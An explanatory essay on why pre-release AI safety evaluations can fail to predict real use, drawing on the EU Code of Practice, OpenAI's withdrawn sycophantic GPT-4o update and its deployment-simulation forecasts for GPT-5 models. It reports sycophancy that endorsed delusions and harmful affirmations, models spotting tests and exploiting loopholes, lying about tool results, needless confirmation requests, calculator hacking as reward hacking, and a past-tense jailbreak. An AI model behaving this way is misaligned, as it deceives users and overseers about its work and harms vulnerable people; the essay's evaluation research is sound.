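# When AI safety tests fail to predict real use: the external validity of pre-release evaluations and the duty to correct risk assessments

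## What a pre-release assessment claims, and how tests can fail to predict real use

Before an AI company releases a powerful new model, it tests the model and uses the results to argue that the risks are acceptable. These tests, called model evaluations, measure what a model can do (its capabilities), what it tends to do (its propensities) and, less often, what happens when people use it. Some are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which testers act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave. Governments have also begun to rely on the results, which makes it more important that they predict what happens outside the test.

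The argument from test to release has four steps. Suppose a chatbot sometimes gives unsafe medical advice. Testers count how often this happens across many test conversations. From that count, the company infers how often it will happen in real use. It then estimates how much harm would follow, which depends on how many users would act on the advice and how badly it would hurt them. Finally, it judges whether that much harm is acceptable. A company can count perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion, because only the count is an observation and the later steps are inferences.

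European law has turned this reasoning into a formal procedure for the most capable models. The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Providers have further duties if a model carries "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the signatories.

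*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) calls the whole process systemic risk assessment. The provider identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. The analysis includes running evaluations, working out how harm could occur, and estimating its probability and severity. To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the provider sets risk tiers in advance, mostly by what a model can do, and checks which ones the model has reached. It explains its reasons in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies, and must revise the report if those reasons no longer hold.

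Providers may express a risk estimate as a number or as a label such as "moderate". The label is much harder to prove wrong than a forecast of 2 failures in 100,000 conversations, which anyone with the right data can check against what happened.

### Internal and external validity

An evaluation has external validity to the degree that its results predict a model's behaviour and effects outside the test. In the Code's glossary, Samwald and colleagues define it as the quality that makes results usable as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". Internal validity is the degree to which a result is correct within the test. Samples that are too small, biased scoring and test answers that leaked into the training data all reduce it. An evaluation is reproducible if other people get consistent results when they run it with the same data, code and conditions.

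A test can be internally valid and reproducible and still be a poor guide to real use. Suppose testers give a chatbot 5,000 medical exam questions that it didn't see in training, and a second team gets the same score. The score is sound, but it is weak evidence about what the chatbot will tell a frightened parent who types an incomplete description of a rash.

Whether a problem affects internal or external validity depends on what the tester claims to measure. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) illustrates this with a token limit, a cap on the amount of text an AI agent may process or produce. An agent is a model that carries out tasks in many steps, usually with tools. If the cap makes the agent fail a test of what the model is able to do, the measurement is wrong and the problem is internal. If the testers set out to measure the model with that particular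 software and token limit, the score is right, and the problem is external, arising when someone applies the score to users with higher limits. Elicitation includes removing such obstacles through better prompts, better tools or more computing time.

Samwald and colleagues suggest that providers demonstrate external validity by documenting the test environment, how varied it is and where it differs from the real world. That is useful, but no one can tell from a list of differences how much they matter.

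### The failure rate as a weighted sum

A little arithmetic helps here. Divide everything people do with a model into contexts: short chats, long chats, coding jobs and so on. Let p(x) be the share of context x in the total, and m(x) the rate at which the model fails in that context. The overall failure rate is

r = Σ p(x)m(x),

where the sum runs over all contexts. A developer who measures r in a test and expects the same r after release is assuming that the sum will come out the same.

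Suppose the chatbot fails in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary chats and in 1 of every 100 long ones. Long chats make up 0.1% of the test but 5% of real use.

| | Share of long chats | Failures from ordinary chats, per 100,000 | Failures from long chats, per 100,000 | Total per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 0.1% | 1 | 1 | about 2 |
| Real use | 5% | 0.95 | 50 | about 51 |

The model and its failure rate in each kind of chat are the same in both rows, yet the total is about 25 times as high in real use. The developer may also have had little chance of noticing the weakness, because a pre-release test of 10,000 conversations with this mix would contain only 10 long ones. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, all 10 would pass about nine times out of ten.

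The failure rates can also change while the mix stays put. Imagine that the released chatbot has a search tool which the testers did not have, and that ordinary chats now fail 10 times in 100,000 instead of once. With long chats still at 0.1%, the total rises from 2 to 11 per 100,000. Much smaller changes can matter. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that rewording a request, with no intention of tricking the model, could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. (Whether to count a rewording as a new context or as a changed failure rate in an old one depends on how finely one draws the contexts. The formula works either way.)

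To get from behaviour to harm, we need another factor, h(x), the average harm caused by a failure in context x. The expected harm per use is then Σ p(x)m(x)h(x). A wrong answer about chest pain does no damage in a quiz but may kill someone who is deciding whether to call an ambulance. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) distinguish an AI system's first-order effects, which are its immediate outputs, from the second-order effects that follow when people use it. They argue that benchmarks measure the outputs but not how people interpret them and act on them.

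Testing a model without users can give a different result from testing it with them. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) discusses a preregistered study by Bean and colleagues with 1,298 participants and ten medical scenarios. The language models did well when tested alone, but people who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than a control group that relied on its usual resources. Some users left out important information, the models misunderstood other users, and some users did not follow good advice. Testing the models alone could not have revealed this, because the failure arose partly in the exchange between user and model.

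### What a clean test can show about rare failures

Suppose now that the testers have the mix exactly right and see no failures at all. How safe is the model?

If the true failure rate is π, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − π)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for π gives the highest failure rate compatible with seeing no failures, at 95% confidence: π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives this formula for small medical trials. For 10,000 runs, the upper limit is about 3 in 10,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a shortcut used by drug-safety specialists, the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit on the risk at roughly 3/n when no adverse event has occurred among n patients.

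At 10 million uses a day, a failure rate of three in 10,000 would mean 3,000 failures a day. This is an upper limit, not a forecast. The true number could be zero, and a test with no failures is consistent with either. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would need about 30 million independent runs without a failure. Running 100 prompts 100 times each yields 10,000 results, but they provide information mainly about those 100 prompts.

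A test that finds no harmful output provides some evidence of safety, but less when the harm is rarer. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much such a result should change a reasonable person's beliefs. Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to produce harmful output for 1 in 100 prompts or for 1 in 200. After 520 prompts (the size of AdvBench, a public benchmark) without a harmful output, the probability of the worse rate drops from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result lowers that probability only to about 44%. Even 100,000 prompts without a harmful output cannot halve the odds of the worse rate if it is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the other rate is half that. Kaur audited eight sets of safety tests and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude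 too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Red-teaming can also strengthen the evidence that a model is safe, without more benchmark prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red-teaming campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single such campaign that fails to break a model provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts. These percentages are invented, so a company would have to establish the rates for its own red team before relying on this comparison.

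Tests can also fail to predict real use because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%. The safest of the five models, Olmo-3-7B, rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

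An automated judge scored these answers, and its mistakes add up over 10,000 tries. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests, even if every answer were harmless. The Olmo result suggests that such errors probably don't explain most of the increase, as long as the judge errs about equally often on every model. A large user base may well make the same request 10,000 times, though few individual users will.

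Developers may be able to forecast such failures without running millions of tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test query will produce a bad answer, then extrapolate how high the worst of these probabilities will rise as the number of queries grows. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. That margin is wide, but the forecasts are still far better than having none. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as real ones, and it addresses the problem of scale but not the long-chat problem.

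### What changes after release

A risk assessment describes a model at one date, and companies, customers and attackers all go on changing things afterwards. The main kinds of change are these:

- New tools. A model that gains access to a web browser, a company's files or a payment system can turn a bad answer into a bad action. Failures may become more frequent and also do more harm.
- Better elicitation. Users and outside developers find prompts, software and computing budgets that draw out abilities the testers never saw.
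- New users. Teenagers, patients or criminals may take up a product that office workers tested, which changes the mix of contexts and sometimes the harm per failure.
- Further training. The provider updates the model, or a customer trains it on data of its own, and earlier measurements of its failure rates may no longer apply.
- Weakened safeguards. People circulate jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's refusals, or strip out the safety training altogether.

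Samwald and colleagues anticipate much of this. They list access to tools, the number of users and the removal of guardrails among the possible sources of systemic risk, and they require a safety margin in the decision to accept a risk. The margin has to allow for capability gains after the assessment, weak elicitation during it and safeguards that people later circumvent. It also has to take account of how accurate similar assessments have been, which a provider can do only if somebody has gone back and checked them.

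The Code calls gathering this evidence "post-market monitoring", and it runs from a model's release until its withdrawal. It can draw on user feedback, outside research and logs of production traffic, meaning the real conversations and tasks that a released model handles. Providers must also consider serious incidents, in which a model leads to one of the grave harms listed in law, and near misses, which could have become serious incidents.

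Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is. If the chatbot's testers suspect that long chats are its weak point and make them half of the test, they will measure about 500 failures per 100,000, ten times the rate in real use. Such a test is sensible for finding faults, but it overestimates how common they are.

Mukundan and colleagues give a real example. Draelos and colleagues had physicians assess 888 answers by four public chatbots to 222 medical questions. Between 5% and 13% of the answers were unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Because this was a red-teaming exercise, those figures do not estimate how often patients get unsafe advice in routine use. Tests of dangerous capabilities can overstate risk for other reasons. Evaluators often test a model with its safeguards removed, and a model that answers hard questions well on its own may still be little help to someone who does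 not know what to ask.

### The "evaluation gap"

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they perform in the world. According to the report, many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they are supposed to measure, for instance because a model can use a shortcut to find the right option in a multiple-choice question. Benchmark scores also do not reliably predict behaviour in real use. Testers cannot think of every way in which a model might fail. For example, putting a harmful request into the past tense has been enough to get round safety training. Shortcuts on multiple-choice questions are a fault in the test itself, so part of the evaluation gap is a failure of internal rather than external validity.

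Bengio and colleagues give two examples, of unequal strength, of scores that failed to predict behaviour. In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models. The study shows that two models with near-identical scores can differ greatly in ways that matter to users. It gives less support to Bengio and colleagues' inference that some harms surface only during deployment, because the researchers found the errors by experiment and a developer could have run the same experiment before release.

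In the other example, medical models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. Bengio and colleagues give no failure rate, and even a very safe model would probably fail a few times in that many interactions.

They also judge that reliable pre-release testing has become harder since early 2025, because models more often detect that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests.

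### Can past conversations stand in for future ones?

Mukundan and colleagues argue that past conversations alone cannot establish what future ones will look like, so building tests from real conversations does not ensure the right mix of contexts. A user's next message depends on the model's last reply, the app's design and the task. Writing down a probability distribution over possible inputs gives no reason to think that future users will follow it. A claim about how often a model will fail therefore needs further assumptions that connect the test data to future use. They argue that a company that cannot defend those assumptions should not present a benchmark average as a guarantee.

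The objection is that p(x) in the formula depends partly on the model. A warmer chatbot may get longer chats. If it fails mainly in long chats, releasing it changes the mix of chats and makes the old data misleading.

This seems logically right, but how much it matters is an empirical question, and some evidence suggests the effect can be modest. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed earlier ChatGPT conversations with newer OpenAI models. For one model, they found that changes in the conversations explained less of their largest errors than flaws in the simulated environment did. But those models were successive versions of one chatbot with much the same users. A company launching a new kind of agent has no comparable conversations to replay.

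Mukundan and colleagues accept that a forecast may be possible for a narrow, well-defined workflow. For anything more open-ended, they recommend testing across a range of plausible scenarios and stating which tasks, users, languages, tools and model version each claim covers.

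## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

Developers can estimate failure rates only for the failures they measure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after mostly encouraging test results. Three days after the rollout began, OpenAI decided to withdraw the update because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's release tests measured it.

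OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29, 2025, and a much fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation). On Monday, April 28, they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

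Some of ChatGPT's answers were silly, and others were dangerous. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a user who asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a dangerous exchange that Bloomberg reported, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

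### What changed in training

OpenAI shapes a chatbot's manner partly by scoring its answers with a mix of reward signals and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, newer data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably increased sycophancy because it can favour agreeable answers. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries much the same. This explanation is plausible, but neither of OpenAI's accounts includes an experiment that separates the changes, so outsiders can't tell how much each one contributed.

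### The checks before release

OpenAI's automated "offline" evaluations scored the model on fixed sets of prompts covering maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The company treated the scores as a proxy for how useful the model would be to users. The scores generally looked good, including those for behaviour.

Poor results on the safety evaluations could block a launch, but these evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users, plus some high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop releases. The update presumably did well on the safety evaluations, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that only the candidates with the highest intelligence and safety scores went on to trials with users. The evaluations were unlikely to catch a model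 praising a bad business plan, because such praise doesn't help a malicious user.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The version that became the April update, which staff called HH, did best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

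The last check was hands-on testing by experienced staff, informally called a "vibe check", and some testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal test. If the employees are right, though, OpenAI had a more specific warning than its own account suggests.

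OpenAI launched the update despite its testers' concerns, because users in the trial had liked the model, and a week later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a programmer, thought the company's biggest mistake was overruling the testers on the basis of automated tests and A/B results.

There is a case for the decision, since a feeling that something is off is hard to act on, and OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine. But the successful A/B test was not evidence against sycophancy or against the testers' concerns, because one would expect people to rate a flattering model highly and come back to it. Later research supports this. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a Stanford study, published in *Science* in March 2026, in which 11 models sided with people in personal dilemmas 49% more often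 than humans did. The 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and came away more convinced that they were right.

OpenAI could have acted before that study, because its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and its rival Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

### An untested trait or a test that did not transfer?

A test fails to transfer when it measures something correctly but real use turns out differently. OpenAI's release tests did not produce a measured rate of sycophancy, so there was no figure to compare with real use. On this reading, the problem was that the tests covered too little. OpenAI mostly described it that way, writing that its offline evaluations "weren't broad or deep enough" to catch the behaviour.

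One can also argue that external validity failed, because OpenAI incorrectly predicted from its tests that the update would be good for users. OpenAI also wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. If people enjoy flattery for a week but resent it after a month, a short trial will mislead even when it measures the right thing.

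This probably doesn't explain what happened in April, because the complaints began right away. They also came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and neither account reports that average ratings fell after the launch. The A/B test may have predicted average approval quite well. The mistake was to treat approval as a sign that the model was serving people well, and including every user in the test would not have fixed that.

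So this looks mainly like a coverage failure. More realistic conditions or a better mix of users can improve a test that doesn't transfer to real use, but they help little when the trait isn't tested at all. With a trial ten times as large, OpenAI would have measured more precisely how much people liked HH. Even deployment simulation, the replay method that Williams and colleagues used, would have reproduced the flattery without anyone noticing unless somebody scored the answers for it.

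OpenAI could check this diagnosis by running a sycophancy test on HH, but neither account includes a score from one. A high score would mean that the test would have caught the problem, while a low score would mean that the test was a poor guide to real use.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative or A/B results look good. It would give more weight to hands-on testing and release some updates first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. In future it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

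Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI replaced the withdrawn update with a version from late March, which staff called GG, and that GG was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. The company kept GG because it didn't want to lose gains in maths, science and coding. A company that only checks whether each version is worse than the one before can miss a trait that builds up over several releases.

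### Is sycophancy now tested, and how well?

Three months later, OpenAI published sycophancy measurements in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for its next main model. In an offline test on a fixed set of realistic conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard version, a drop of about 64%. In early A/B tests on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The offline test got the direction and rough size of the change right, which is decent evidence of external validity.

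However, OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If similar automated graders produced the training score and both sets of results, GPT-5 may have partly learned to avoid the kinds of flattery that the graders detect. The live figures are also relative, so they don't show how common sycophantic answers were.

Since then, the published tests have shifted towards more serious harms. In October 2025 OpenAI added test sets for emotional reliance and mental health. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026) cover ChatGPT's default models from May and August 2026. Their safety results include long conversations with simulated users in distress but no separate sycophancy score. OpenAI may still measure sycophancy internally, but readers of these documents can't track how it changes between models.

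With the August release, OpenAI again gave live results more weight than a warning, somewhat as it had in April 2025. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of the model's messages that complied with policy fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, so violations tripled. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in its online trial, released the model and said it would investigate the disparity. Looking for the harmful behaviour itself in live use was an improvement on asking whether users were pleased, although a trial could still miss a rare failure.

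Outside evidence also points to progress. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT*, researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 safer than GPT-4o, and Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol encouraged delusions and dependence less. Yet Tom's Guide reports that on October 29, 2026, OpenAI was still adjusting GPT-6 for free users to cut excessively flattering language.

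Sycophancy benchmarks measure different behaviors, which limits what any one score can reveal. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when challenged. According to the review *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), SYCON Bench measures how quickly a model gives way over a long argument, and ELEPHANT measures excessive validation of the user's self-image. The April update's best-known failures were closest to what ELEPHANT measures, so a test of whether the model stuck to correct facts might have missed them.

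Measurements of sycophancy are also fragile. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, reports that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user's message is phrased as a question instead of an assertion. It also reports that researchers typically rely on automated judges that nobody has checked against human perception. Models also sometimes change their answers erratically, regardless of what the user wants. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) corrected for this on medical questions and found consistently lower sycophancy scores.

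### The lawsuits

On October 14, 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI, chiefly alleging that its safety claims were unfounded. The states cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulates users and makes them dependent (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Many private suits make related claims, including one in which Michael Lines alleges that GPT-4o validated his belief that he was Jesus Christ during a manic episode that ended in a suicide attempt (Reuters, *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'*, 2026). OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026.

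These are allegations, and several concern conversations that began well before the April update. Adam Raine, a California teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI over his suicide, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* describes another case, in which the alleged conversations run from January 2024 to July 2025. The suits are therefore more relevant to GPT-4o in general than to the few days in April when the update was live, and they are weak evidence about how well OpenAI tests for sycophancy now.

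### Does sycophancy count as a systemic risk?

The main argument for treating sycophancy as a systemic risk under the EU's AI Act is scale, since an update to a default model changes how it responds to hundreds of millions of people within a day or two. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

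That last figure can't show how many people ChatGPT made worse. Some people in any group of 800 million will be psychotic or manic, and the figure has no comparison group. OpenAI also took the sample months after withdrawing HH.

It is also unclear whether sycophancy is specific to the most capable models, as the Act's definition requires. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* found that smaller models in the open Qwen 3 family were more sycophantic on medical questions. But according to *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Perez and colleagues had earlier found that larger models more often repeated the user's preferred answer on matters of opinion. One could argue that a more capable model is more dangerous even if it flatters less often, because its flattery is more convincing.

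The April update alone was probably not a systemic risk, since none of these figures measures the harm done in the few days it was in use. Persistent sycophancy in a default chatbot is much more likely to be one. Even if only one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users at the time came to serious harm, that would be 5,000 people.

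## Forecasting the GPT-5 models' misbehaviour and checking it after release

When OpenAI released the April 2025 update, it had no forecast of sycophancy to compare with real use. It has since begun to make such forecasts for other kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI described the method in a June 2026 study. They replay old ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased model, count the bad replies, and count again once the model is in use. The forecasts were right about the direction of most large changes, but overall they were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change, and one was wrong by a factor of 21.

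### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Sample real conversations. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Regenerate the next reply. The unreleased model answers the message in an environment built to resemble ChatGPT.
3. Look for new faults. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
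4. Freeze the estimates. The researchers fix the instructions of an automated grader for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. Measure again. After release, the same grader with the same instructions reads real conversations with the new model.

The researchers then check whether they missed an important kind of misbehaviour, whether the known kinds became more or less common as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were to the actual rates.

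In terms of the weighted sum Σ p(x)m(x), deployment simulation takes the mix of contexts, p, from the old model's users and the failure rates, m, from the new model:

forecast = Σ p_old(x) m_new(x).

The real rate after release is Σ p_new(x) m_new(x). The forecast matches this rate if people keep using ChatGPT in much the same way and the model behaves the same way in the simulated environment as in the real one.

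This largely solves the long-chat problem, because long chats appear in the sample as often as in recent use, even if no one suspects beforehand that they matter. But the earlier replies in those chats come from the old model, and the simulation stops after one new reply. If a new model gradually drew a user into a delusion over fifty replies, the method would catch only what the model did in its first reply after taking over from the old one. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. This is somewhat reassuring about average rates, but less so about a fault that builds up slowly in a few conversations.

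Real conversations also look less like tests. GPT-5.2 classed simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

### What the researchers predicted, and when

The study uses about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before they answer, of four successive models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Each forecast requires conversations with an earlier model, so the four releases yield three sets of forecasts. The researchers reconstructed the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact, and made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts without having seen the outcome.

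The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are types of disallowed content, such as harassment, sexual content and encouraging users to depend on the chatbot. The other nine mostly involve deception, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking did the grading.

The researchers compared their forecasts with two simpler ones. One assumed that each fault would be as common as in the previous model. The other used scores from OpenAI's standard safety tests, which consist of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. To convert these scores into rates, the researchers fitted a line, on logarithmic scales, to the scores and real rates of three earlier models. Three points are few for such a fit, so this forecast was probably easier to beat.

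They registered three hypotheses: that the simulation would beat the no-change forecast, that it would beat the standard tests, and that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003% or more.

Preregistration is meant to stop researchers from adjusting their methods once they know the results, and here it worked only in part. The team registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, when the model had been in use for weeks. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21, so both sets of forecasts were blind, but only the first set was made before release. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes, both of which had favoured their own method. They corrected both and published the results for every stage, so outsiders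 can see that the corrections mattered.

### Large changes

When the rate of a fault rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases. In the subset where the researchers could compare it with the standard tests, the simulation was right in 92% of cases and the tests were right in 54%.

The comparison rests on only 13 cases, nine of them from the two releases that the researchers reconstructed afterwards. The simulation was right in 12 cases and the tests in seven. Three of the tests' six misses concerned extremism, on which every model had a perfect score, so the tests gave no indication of direction. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the tests seven. A test that every model passes is a weakness, but those three cases do not show how well the tests predict when models' scores differ.

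Smaller changes were much harder to predict. Of the other 14 comparisons, the simulation predicted 8 correctly and the standard tests 9, about as many as expected from coin tosses. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported that the simulation predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time, but did not mention that this figure covers only large changes in some categories.

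The simulation also estimated GPT-5.4's rates more accurately than the standard tests in six of the nine categories where both gave an estimate (p = 0.047). But with the forecasts registered before release, the p-value was 0.13. Because the lower p-value depends on corrections made after the outcomes were known, Williams and colleagues don't treat it as confirmation of their hypothesis.

Some of GPT-5.4's rates show how good and how bad the forecasts could be. The figures are incidents per 100,000 replies:

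| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

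The forecast for lying about tools is the best evidence for the method. GPT-5.4 misstated or invented tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation predicted this increase almost exactly.

### Why "nothing will change" was hard to beat

The researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual outcome. If the forecast rate is p and the grader flags K of N replies, the penalty per reply is

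−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N.

On this measure, the simulation beat the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories but was slightly worse on average. The result does not support the first hypothesis (p = 0.66).

Common faults count for more in this score than rare ones. Compared with the no-change forecast, the simulation gained most on lying about tools and lost most on fabricated facts, and the two nearly cancelled out. Calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit, but the simulation would have been slightly behind even without it. One of the two corrected mistakes was in GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which the team had entered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. This error made the no-change forecast look much worse than it was.

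Williams and colleagues give two reasons for the result. Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, and the simulation has a fixed bias that puts it at the greatest disadvantage where rates change little. The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 where they changed less.

This explains the result, but it doesn't make the forecasts more useful to someone deciding whether to release a model, because nobody knows beforehand which rates will change. A no-change forecast is accurate only for rates that stay about the same. The better defence of the simulation is that a company has more to lose from missing a tripling in a rate than from being 20% off, and a no-change forecast can never predict an increase.

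The study's correlation of 0.91 between predicted and real rates, measured on a logarithmic scale across all 60 forecasts, also calls for caution. Some faults are far more common than others whatever the model, so even a crude forecast will correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for copying GPT-5.2's rates, with a median error of about 1.5-fold for both.

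### Emotional reliance and the release decision

The failed forecast for emotional reliance deserves more attention than it has had. This category covers replies that encourage harmful dependency, one of the harms at issue in the GPT-4o lawsuits. GPT-5.4 had been forecast to produce such replies slightly less often than GPT-5.2, but it produced them about two and a half times as often. In OpenAI's test with simulated users, the share of acceptable replies on emotional reliance rose from 95.3% to 98.5%, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), so two quite different methods gave no warning of the increase. Such replies were still rare, at about one reply in 3,100, and the increase may be partly due to what users talked about in those weeks.

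The system card included early versions of the forecasts, including a rate of 9.6 such replies per 100,000. OpenAI expected the real rates to be lower than its estimates because ChatGPT has safeguards beyond the model's training. It used the forecasts mainly to check for worrying increases, and concluded that the release was unlikely to produce "very significant increases" in disallowed or misaligned behaviour.

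Five of the 20 rates more than doubled: extremism, calculator hacking, lying about tools, emotional reliance and hate. None of the five exceeded 0.21% of replies, and OpenAI did not define "very significant", so readers could defend or reject the conclusion. The numerical forecasts are much less open to interpretation.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 introduced a small but odd form of dishonesty, in which it sometimes used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking, which means earning reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The answer may well be right, but the user gets a false impression of where it came from.

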